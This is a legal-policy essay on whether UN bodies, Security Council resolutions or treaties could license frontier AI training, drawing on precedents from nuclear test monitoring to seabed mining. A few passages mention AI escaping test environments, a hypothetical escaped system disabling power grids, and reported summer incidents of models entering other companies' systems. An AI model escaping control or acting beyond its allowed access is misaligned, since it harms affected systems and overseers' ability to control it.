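The first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, attracted more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a study of the participants' statements by three legal scholars, found little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) adds that the United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. The co-chairs of the next meeting must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities before its results go to a wider UN review of digital policy. These understandings would have political weight at most. At the same review, during the session that starts in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the two bodies and whether to change their terms.

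No state asked for a vote when the Assembly created the bodies, and the European Union welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the Panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and many American allies voted in favour, The Republic reported. The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The legal argument is weak because Article 13 expressly lets the Assembly initiate studies on economic and social cooperation. Losing the vote cost the United States only its share of a small administrative expense, because the Panel has no authority over it.

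In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue by a much closer vote, 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, but 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing the Russian agency TASS, reports 42 and lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters.

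Accounts of the disagreement also differ. A Russian diplomat said that Western states disliked passages on sharing technology and preventing an AI monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the European Union objected that the draft tried to influence the digital policy review in advance, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. The 57 votes probably did not reflect opposition to international oversight as such, since they included Norway, which together with Finland had launched the September appeal for an international institution. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but adopting it would give states no new duty concerning training runs.

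### UNIDO, the test-ban commission and the Financial Action Task Force

States can later give a body created by resolution its own treaty. The Assembly set up the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in November 1966 to help poorer countries industrialise. States adopted a constitution for it in 1979, and that treaty entered into force in June 1985, after at least eighty ratifying states had agreed that it should. UNIDO then became a specialised agency with its own members and budget. The change took almost nineteen years and made UNIDO independent of the Assembly, but gave it no authority to regulate factories. Separate membership also allowed governments to leave. The United States, which had helped to pay UNIDO's administrative costs through the regular UN budget while UNIDO was part of the UN, left at the end of 1996.

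An AI body could follow the same route, starting with research and technical help and gaining a treaty once governments trusted it. Its early work might make the treaty easier to negotiate by giving governments a trained staff and some shared technical methods, but the treaty would still need the same number of ratifications.

The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got much closer to real verification without a treaty in force. The treaty's signatories created the commission by resolution on 19 November 1996 so that a monitoring system would be ready when the treaty took effect. About 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are now working. They pick up seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive traces. They detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, although North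 Korea has never signed the treaty.

The founding resolution gave the commission the legal capacity to make agreements, which it uses to negotiate with the countries that host its stations. Each agreement binds the host because the host has consented to it. A resolution could create an AI body in the same way, and separate agreements with willing countries would give it access to particular data centres.

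The commission cannot, however, use the treaty's strongest tool, the on-site inspection, in which a team searches the area of a suspected explosion. The treaty's executive council will be able to approve inspections, but it will not exist until the treaty is in force. The commission has rehearsed inspections with the host's permission, including a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, but it would have no right to send inspectors if its instruments recorded a suspicious explosion.

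The missing power would matter even more for AI. Instruments in other countries can record the shock from a nuclear explosion, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. An observer abroad might notice a large data centre from its size, heat and power lines, but could not tell from these whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions, so an AI body would need access inside the host country from the beginning.

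The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It publishes standards, and experts from other countries assess how well each country applies them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. In the worst cases, the task force calls on other countries to take countermeasures against a country's financial system. Its standards are not binding treaty law, but many governments have written them into domestic law, and banks treat listed countries as riskier.

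In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that inflows of foreign capital fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country went on the grey list. The exact size is open to doubt because listed countries often have other problems that drive investors away. But governments act as if the list matters. Pakistan, which was on it from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of laws to get off it.

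A task force on AI might do the same with chips by publishing safety standards and listing countries whose data centres did not meet them. Suppliers could then refuse to sell advanced chips there. This would put real pressure on a small country trying to attract developers who wanted to avoid regulation at home, but it would be much less effective against the United States or China. The financial task force's list works largely because banks everywhere want access to dollars and to its members' markets. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on who really owns companies, but the United States did not go on the grey list. A law Congress passed to fix the problem took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from its reporting duty.

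### Whether repeated resolutions could become law

Some lawyers hope that Assembly resolutions on AI, if repeated for long enough, will become customary law. A rule becomes customary law only if states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and resolutions can be evidence of it because they record what governments are willing to declare as law.

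In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the International Court of Justice considered whether General Assembly resolutions had helped create a customary ban on using nuclear weapons. The Assembly had requested the opinion, and the Court issued it on the same day that it declined the WHO's request for one. The Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, when it first did so by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Court accepted that a series of resolutions might show a rule gradually forming, depending on their wording and the conditions in which the Assembly adopted them. But several of these resolutions had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence. The Court found that the resolutions showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but did not establish that states believed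 their use was illegal, as a customary ban would require.

The case for an AI rule is weaker at present. Resolution 79/325 passed by consensus, but it contains no duty about training for states to accept. The Russian draft also prohibits nothing, and it had the support of about 44% of the states that voted or abstained, compared with 54% for the 1961 declaration. The Assembly could not create a licence requirement by repeating these texts, however often it did so.

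Suppose the Assembly instead declared every year that no training run above 10^26 FLOP is lawful without an international licence, with 150 states voting in favour and the United States against. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases (1969), the Court looked for practice that included the states "whose interests are specially affected". Practice that left out the country with most of the leading developers would hardly qualify. The United States could also claim to be a persistent objector, a state that escapes a customary rule by opposing it clearly and consistently while the rule is forming. Its February 2026 statement against the Panel would support that claim only a little, because the statement concerned the UN's mandate and not a duty to obtain licences. However, the United States could easily make its objection more specific.

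Resolutions have had more effect when the leading states supported them. In 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted principles for the use of outer space, and both the United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect them. Most of the principles went into a binding treaty four years later. On AI, a resolution that the United States and China both accepted as a statement of law would carry far more legal weight than a long series of resolutions that one of them opposed.

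Even then, custom could not set up a licensing office, appoint inspectors or pay them. It could more plausibly produce a general duty of care. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the Court held that states must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that risks serious harm across a border, because states had widely accepted such assessments. If many countries made developers test dangerous models before release, a similar duty might eventually emerge for AI. Each state would carry out the duty through its own authorities, and no international body would gain the right to refuse a training run.

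### What such a body could do for AI

An AI body created by resolution could start work on standards within months. It could specify how to measure training compute, or which tests a developer should run to see whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A legislature could then make the standard compulsory in its own country, as governments have done with the financial task force's standards. The body could also publish reports on named developers and identify those that had refused to answer its questions. Adding such reports to the Panel's mandate would be useful and would not require any legal power over the companies.

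Incident notices could begin in the same way. In 1961 the Assembly asked states to report the objects they launched into space, and the UN opened a public register. The United States and the Soviet Union both supplied information, and in 1976 a treaty made registration mandatory for its parties. A register for AI could collect reports of models escaping their test environments, and perhaps advance notice of very large training runs. Governments might be less willing to report on AI than on satellites, which others can see in orbit anyway. An AI incident may stay secret unless the company or one of its employees discloses it, so the register would probably miss some of the most embarrassing cases.

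Inspectors could also visit a data centre if the host state agreed and the operator let them in. The 2013 investigation of chemical weapons in Syria shows what such visits can achieve. The Secretary-General had held a mandate from the Assembly since 1987 to investigate reported use of these weapons. Syria, which had not yet joined the treaty banning them, asked for an investigation in March, but the two sides argued over which sites the team could visit, and it reached Damascus only in August. Three days later, rockets hit the nearby suburb of Ghouta. The inspectors got permission to go there and confirmed that the weapon was sarin. A five-month argument over access to a data centre would last more than twice as long as the training run for Llama 3.1.

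The host can also end the arrangement. In 1956 the Assembly sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt with Egypt's consent. Egypt withdrew that consent in May 1967, and the Secretary-General ordered the force to leave.

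## Binding decisions of the UN Security Council

If the Security Council orders a government under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to admit inspectors, the government has no right to send them away. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and has promised to obey such orders, so the Council can bind countries that would never join a treaty on AI. But the United States and China can each veto an order, including one that concerns their own developers.

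### The steps to a binding order

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Before it can impose measures under Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to civil wars, coups, terrorism and, in September 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. An escaped AI system that was disabling power grids in several countries could qualify by the same reasoning. But the finding alone would not oblige anyone to act. In the Ebola resolution, the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It called on states to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the affected countries, but did not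 require them to.

Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose measures that do not involve armed force, such as cutting off trade, communications and diplomatic relations. These are only examples, so the Council could also ban the sale of AI chips to a country. Article 42 allows military action if such measures would be inadequate or have failed. The UN has no army, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use force, as it did in 1990 to end Iraq's occupation of Kuwait.

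Article 25 of the UN Charter legally obliges member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Whether a paragraph of a resolution is a decision depends largely on its wording. "Decides" normally creates a duty, while "urges" and "calls upon" usually do not, and many resolutions contain both kinds of wording. A government cannot avoid the duty by arguing that AI regulation is its own affair. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

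A government cannot use a conflicting treaty to justify disobeying a binding Council decision, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over those in any other agreement. Libya had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and in 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to protect its right to try them itself under a treaty on aviation crimes. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council ordered Libya to surrender the men. The Court then declined to intervene, by eleven votes to five, because its preliminary view was that the Council's order prevailed over the treaty. Similarly, a trade agreement to supply chips would not excuse a country from obeying a Council ban on the sale.

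Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the Council's voting rules. A procedural decision, such as putting a subject on the agenda, needs nine votes, and no member can veto it. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but it fails if a permanent member votes against it. The Council has long let a resolution pass when a permanent member abstains, although the Charter appears to require all five to vote in favour. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

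A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on Chapter VII measures against itself. Permanent members rarely abstain in either case. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution, supported by eleven members, that demanded its withdrawal.

### Laws for every state: resolutions 1373 and 1540

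For most of its history, the Council gave orders about particular countries or conflicts. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, its fifteen members unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, deny terrorists refuge and freeze their assets. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had four at the time of the attacks. The resolution made them binding on all 189 countries that were then UN members, with no end date.

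The Council also created a committee to monitor what states did. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a report on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, traces the Council's present counter-terrorism system to this resolution. By 2026, it had become hard for members to agree even on a non-binding statement on terrorism, partly because they argued over how to refer to new technology.

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, used the same method against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Investigators had recently exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose associates sold equipment for enriching uranium to several countries. The existing weapons treaties mainly restrained governments, and they left large gaps where private dealers were concerned. The Council therefore ordered every state to

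- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain these weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them; and
- account for and guard related materials, and control their export.

The states on the Council also sit on the 1540 Committee, which monitors how countries carry out these duties. The Committee asks countries for reports, and more than 180 have sent at least one. It also records their laws in a standard table, matches countries that need help with those that offer it, and visits countries that invite it. A small group of experts assists the Committee, whose current mandate runs until November 2032.

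The Committee cannot enter a laboratory without permission, investigate a suspected smuggler or punish a state for having no law. It is not a sanctions committee and can only report problems to the Council. The resolution's duties are binding, but it calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and each government initially decides what those words require. Countries with little industry have often been slow to pass the required laws, and the Committee has had to rely on persuasion and technical help.

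### Inspectors in Iraq

The Council has gone much further against a single country. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. On 3 April the Council adopted resolution 687, by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, and set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to let a new UN Special Commission destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. The inspectors could go wherever they chose, and they soon found a large secret effort to enrich uranium that the IAEA's ordinary safeguards had missed.

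Iraq resisted the inspectors from the start. In September 1991 its soldiers surrounded an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it from leaving with documents on the nuclear programme. Iraq gave way after pressure from the Council, but such confrontations continued for years. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

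The Council tried again on 8 November 2002 with resolution 1441, which all fifteen members supported. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and gave inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, including the presidential palaces. The inspectors could also seal off a site during a search, take records and interview officials outside the country. Iraq accepted within five days. Inspectors carried out more than 700 visits in under four months and found no stocks of banned weapons ready for use. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, without a new authorisation from the Council.

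Iraq admitted the inspectors because it was in an exceptionally weak position. It had lost a war, and the ceasefire depended on its accepting the terms. The embargo on its oil, in place since August 1990, would stay until the Council was satisfied. By late 2002 an American invasion force was gathering nearby. The permanent members also agreed, at least at first, that Iraq should disarm. During the 1990s France, Russia and China turned against the embargo, and Iraq found it easier to obstruct the inspections.

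A Security Council order could open the data centres of a small, isolated country to inspection. It is hard to imagine what would make the United States or China accept the same order, even if it somehow passed.

### The Tadić ruling

The Council can also give binding powers to a new body. In May 1993, during the war in Bosnia, it created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia by resolution, because a treaty would have taken too long and the states concerned might have refused to join. The tribunal's first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Charter gave the Council no power to set up a court.

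The tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected this argument on 2 October 1995. The judges accepted that the Council's powers have legal limits, but held that an armed conflict was plainly a threat to the peace. They found that Article 41 covers a tribunal, even though it does not mention courts, because its list contains only examples and a tribunal does not involve armed force. Tadić had also objected that the Council could not delegate judicial powers it did not have. The judges replied that the Council had not delegated any powers, because it had set up the tribunal as a means of restoring peace. They were ruling on the legality of their own court, which is a reason for caution. But states went on funding the tribunal until it closed in 2017, and the Council also created a similar one for Rwanda.

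By this reasoning, the Council could create an AI inspectorate or licensing office and oblige every state to obey it. In 1997, however, the same Appeals Chamber held in the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states but could not punish a state that ignored one. It could only make a finding of non-compliance and report it to the Council. If an AI office ordered a government to halt a training run and the government refused, the office would likewise have to report its finding to the Council. The Council would then need to hold another vote, which any permanent member could veto.

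### Whether the Council may legislate

A general law on AI training would be closer to resolutions 1373 and 1540 than to the tribunal in *Tadić*, which dealt with one war. Some governments and lawyers have doubted from the beginning that the Council has the authority to make such general laws.

They argue from the structure of the Charter. Chapter VII gives the Council exceptional powers for emergencies, and states accepted those powers in 1945 on that understanding. States normally make general rules by treaty, so that each can decide whether to accept them. Even on regulating armaments, Article 26 only has the Council draw up plans to submit to the members. If the Council could impose general rules whenever it saw a general danger, nine governments could bind the other 184 without negotiating with them. During the debates on resolution 1540, India warned that legislation by the Council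 could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, which was then on the Council and voted for the resolution, questioned whether a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto should oversee the spread of weapons.

Defenders reply that Article 39 covers "any" threat to the peace and does not require the Council to name a country. A terrorist group or an arms dealer can move to whichever state has the weakest laws, so orders to a few states would not remove the danger. In 2005, the legal scholar Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council could legislate, but only within limits, including that its measures must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. Defenders can also point out that most states reported to the two committees, that the Council has renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate several times, and that no large group of states has refused to comply on the ground that the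 resolutions were unlawful.

The Council has already required states to keep money and nerve gas from terrorists, which makes it difficult to argue that it can never legislate. That precedent gives less support to a law on AI. Almost every government already agreed with the aim of those earlier duties, most of which came from existing treaties or filled gaps between them. Governments do not agree that anyone should need permission to train a model, and no treaty contains such a rule for the Council to borrow. Training is also a lawful industry with many benefits, so a general ban on unlicensed training runs would be harder to justify as proportionate.

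Courts check the Council somewhat, but mostly indirectly. The International Court of Justice has no general power to annul a Council decision. The best-known challenge came from Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in the European Union's courts. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets to comply. He had no hearing and saw no evidence against him.

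On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's own regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. They held that the regulation had to respect fundamental rights even though it carried out a binding order, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property. The EU listed him again after giving him a short summary of the reasons, and he won again in court. The Security Council's committee removed him from its list in October 2012, before the last appeal ended in July 2013.

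The member states still had a duty to the UN to freeze Kadi's money, but under EU law they could no longer use that regulation to do it. An AI developer might bring a similar challenge if the Council relied on secret intelligence to order European governments to close the developer's data centre. The *Kadi* judgments also had some effect on the Council, which created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. A licensing body would be much less exposed to such challenges if it gave developers reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal from the start.

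### An AI version of resolution 1540

The Council could most easily adopt a resolution about AI and weapons of mass destruction. It could order states to forbid the use of AI to develop biological weapons, to make developers test their models for this ability, and to make them protect the most dangerous models from theft. Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making such weapons by any means, and to prohibit others from assisting them. Those laws would cover a developer who knowingly helped a terrorist group, but they might not cover one who carelessly released a dangerous model. A new resolution could require states to prohibit that as well.

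A more ambitious resolution would regulate training itself, for example by requiring every state to prohibit runs above 10^26 FLOP unless a national authority had licensed them. The duty would apply everywhere at once, including in countries that might otherwise attract developers with lax rules. Resolution 1540 is a fair precedent because it required states to set up export controls, which usually work through licences.

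But each state would issue its own licences. One government might refuse half the applications while another approved all of them, and both could claim to have "appropriate effective" laws. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation that is not acting under the lawful authority of a state. If an AI resolution used this definition, a company with its government's permission could fall outside the prohibition.

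To set up an international licence, the Council would have to create a body that itself decides on applications. It has done something similar once, in the oil-for-food programme, which is not widely seen as a success. Under the programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. A committee of the Council's members reviewed the contracts, and because it worked by consensus, any member could put one on hold. The United States placed most of the holds, often because it feared the goods could have a military use. By 2002, holds covered goods worth about $5 billion. The Council then replaced the system with a list of items that needed review and let most other goods through.

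An AI licensing committee that worked this way would let China and the United States block each other's training runs, which neither would accept. Independent experts could decide by majority vote instead, but the permanent members would then have to give up control over individual decisions.

Chapter VII measures respond to a threat, and a standing licensing system would have to last as long as companies train powerful models, which could be indefinitely. The law does not clearly forbid this, since resolution 1373 has been in force for 25 years, but the veto makes it politically harder. Ending a resolution that has no expiry date takes a new decision, which any permanent member can block. A government worried about being unable to end the system would insist on an expiry date, and then a single veto could end the system by preventing its renewal. A permanent member could also veto lowering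 the FLOP threshold as algorithms improved, unless the Council had delegated that task to the new body.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The United Kingdom called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The briefing on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, chose the subject.

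In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other companies' systems that summer, although both developers had promised better security. He concluded that models could act outside the limits their designers set and that the risk was serious enough for the Council to take up. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. In the Council chamber, Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

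The strongest legal argument concerns biological and chemical weapons. The Council declared in resolution 1540 that the spread of these weapons is a threat to the peace, so it would only need to find that frontier models contribute to that spread. The summer's incidents are weaker evidence because, though serious, they caused no deaths and did not bring states close to conflict. The Council may act before harm occurs, and Barrot's warning about loss of control could justify doing so if enough members believed it.

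The Council can discuss almost any subject that bears on international security without finding a threat under Article 39, so being within its purview is a much lower standard. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists the meeting's four guiding questions, which concerned the risks, the responses of states and others, diplomatic and confidence-building measures, and ways to evaluate and verify models. France had not proposed that the Council impose any duties.

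In *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, called for governments to license frontier AI like other critical technologies and make liability insurance compulsory. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forced them to keep going. They had said they would slow down if they could, and he told the Council that "they can." He compared AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where national authorities issue most of the licences. The Council could support such a system with a resolution similar to Resolution 1540, without creating an international licensing office.

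The company heads who spoke after him focused on standards and information. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common ways to measure capabilities and fast reporting of incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for states to verify one another's commitments. Of the proposals made that day, Amodei's ban is the closest to something the Council has already done.

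The United States rejected international control. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures". He wanted the Council to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes his reason: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to incident reports, which would help governments understand the technology.

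Kratsios also said that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. His statement is a very clear indication of how the United States would vote, but it would fail as a legal argument because the country accepted the Council's authority when it ratified the Charter in 1945.

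China's position was less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He said technology giants should submit to "regulation by law and oversight by the public", but each country could arrange that for itself. According to dpa-AFX, his main complaint was that unnamed "major Powers" use a monopoly on technology to keep their lead. China might therefore see a cap on training as a way to preserve the American advantage, particularly if the cap took effect while American models were ahead.

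Britain and Russia, the other two permanent members, also differed. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported rigorous testing and "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be among governments and work by consensus, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. At least two permanent members thus opposed international control in principle.

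In a Council debate on 24 November, Guterres repeated his request for a multilateral framework. He also called for common baselines for frontier systems and named the Assembly's Panel and Dialogue as the means of building cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### When the main subjects hold a veto

A rule on training matters chiefly for the United States and China, and each can veto any Chapter VII resolution that would bind it. The Council can impose obligations on Iraq or Libya without their consent, but it needs American and Chinese agreement almost as much as a treaty would.

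A resolution would still have some advantages if both countries agreed to it. The Council could adopt it in a day, and the American president could instruct his ambassador to vote for it without the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty requires. It would bind all 193 UN members, and a state could not escape it by withdrawing from an AI treaty. But enforcement would require both countries to agree again, because either one could veto any finding that it had broken the rule and any penalty. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate in the atomic talks of 1946, attacked the veto for this reason.

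The veto also protects the allies of permanent members. If an American company built a data centre in an allied country and trained a model there above the limit, the United States could veto measures against that country just as it could veto measures against itself. China could do the same for its partners.

*Aware but Unwired*, a study of the Council from the Center on International Cooperation, finds that the permanent members lack the consensus needed even for a new subsidiary body on AI. It recommends using existing tools instead, such as regular briefings and expert panels, and clarifying when AI could amount to a threat under Article 39. It also argues that the Council's debates help form customary law by repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". That may work for ideas the major powers accept, but the statements of 23 September are better read as evidence that no common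 rule exists on control of training.

The United States and China have more reason to agree on rules for other countries than on rules for themselves. Neither wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and both voted for resolution 1540. They had also just negotiated a narrow bilateral arrangement on AI incidents. The Council might pass a resolution requiring all states to guard advanced models and report their theft, since Washington and Beijing could comply through their own agencies. They might even support a ban on unlicensed training in other countries, which would also protect their lead.

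Other governments would probably object to such a ban for the reason Pakistan gave in 2004. The five permanent members would police a technology that two of them dominate, while exempting themselves in practice, if not in law. Developing countries could not veto the resolution, but it would fail if seven of the ten elected members withheld their votes. If it passed over their protests, the Council would depend on reluctant governments to enforce it.

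Changing the veto is not a realistic way to get AI measures through the Council. France has an initiative to limit the veto's use, but Anews' *France expects next UN chief to reform, strengthen organization* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting civilians in places such as Sudan and Gaza, so it would not affect decisions on AI. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, so a government that vetoed an AI measure would have to defend itself in public, but the measure would remain blocked. Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter, and under Article 108 no amendment enters into force until all five permanent members have ratified it.

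## How an international licence could reach a private company

Treaties and Security Council resolutions normally impose duties on states, but companies train most frontier models. If an international body refused permission for a training run, the developer could carry on unless some law required it to stop. A treaty could create that requirement through direct licensing, in which the company applies to the international body and must obey its decision. Under indirect licensing, each state instead promises to forbid unlicensed runs on its territory, and a national agency handles the applications. Negotiators could also combine the two, so that the international body decides each application and national courts enforce the decision.

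Most treaties reach companies indirectly, through national law. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member country to pass a law banning people and companies under its jurisdiction from making chemical weapons. Lawyers call this domestic implementation. Direct power over companies is rarer, but the International Seabed Authority has it over deep-seabed mining, and the European Commission has it over AI models sold in Europe.

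### Contracts with the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Its power comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties. Mining companies are mostly interested in nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

To apply to the Authority, a company needs a sponsor that is a party to the convention, normally the state whose nationality the company has. The company then submits a plan of work, which a commission of experts reviews. If the experts recommend approval, the plan goes ahead unless the Authority's Council rejects it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's interest groups. The company and the Authority then sign a contract, which for exploration lasts up to fifteen years.

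Under the convention, the Authority can inspect the equipment a contractor uses on the seabed. It can fine the company, and it can suspend or end the contract if the company ignores warnings and commits serious, persistent and wilful violations. The Authority must give the company a reasonable chance to challenge these penalties before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international court in Hamburg, before carrying them out. It can enforce emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment without this delay. Every party to the convention must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would a judgment of its own highest court. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, requiring a developer to stop a dangerous training run at once but allowing it to challenge the fine afterwards.

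In a unanimous advisory opinion of February 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a sponsoring state must use due diligence to make its company comply. The state must pass laws and actively supervise the company, and a private contract with the company is not enough. A sponsor that has done all this is not liable if the company causes damage anyway. The judges worried about "sponsoring States of convenience", so they said that developing countries have the same basic duties as rich ones. An AI treaty would have a similar problem if developers could set up subsidiaries in whichever country supervised them least.

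The Authority has signed about thirty exploration contracts since 2001, but it has never approved commercial mining because its members have not agreed on the rules. So direct licensing has worked so far only for exploration, where companies have little money to make and can do less harm than by mining.

No state owns the deep seabed, so a mining company wants a contract from the Authority to protect its claim against rivals and reassure its investors. A data centre, by contrast, stands on a state's territory, and its operator already has the rights it needs. An AI body would have nothing comparable to offer a developer unless states made its licence valuable by denying unlicensed developers access to chips or customers.

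### The American route around the Authority

The United States never joined the convention. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to mine in international waters. The American government claims this right as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The law had little effect on commercial mining until April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits.

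The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied that same month through an American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries had exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In January 2026 the company replaced its first application with a larger one, which raised the area for commercial mining from about 25,000 to about 65,000 square kilometres. According to the company's *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application* (2026), the application uses data from 27 research cruises across two areas, NORI-D and TOML-F, which its subsidiaries had explored under those contracts. The company in effect used work done under the Authority's system to prepare an application outside that system.

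NOAA found that the application met all the requirements of the American law, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In November the company expected a final decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over an exploration application. They allege that NOAA failed to show the public the documents that the 1980 law requires, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). A win would therefore protect the right to comment on American permits, but would not establish that the company needs the Authority's permission.

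The American legal position is stronger than its critics often suggest, because a treaty does not bind a country that has not joined it. The critics reply that the treaty's main rule, that nobody may take the minerals outside the international system, has become customary law. They can point to the United States' vote for a 1970 General Assembly declaration calling the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". But the United States passed its own mining law before the convention existed and has maintained ever since that the high seas are open to its miners, so it has a good claim to be a persistent objector. No international court has decided the question.

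The Authority can still put pressure on the company. In July 2025 its Council asked the expert commission to investigate whether any contractors had breached their duties by helping others to mine outside the system. The convention also forbids its parties to recognise rights to minerals taken from the area without the Authority's approval, which could cause trouble for a buyer or smelter in Japan or Europe. Allseas, the company's partner in developing its collecting equipment, is based in Switzerland, which is a party to the convention. These pressures could make an American permit worth less, though they would not cancel it.

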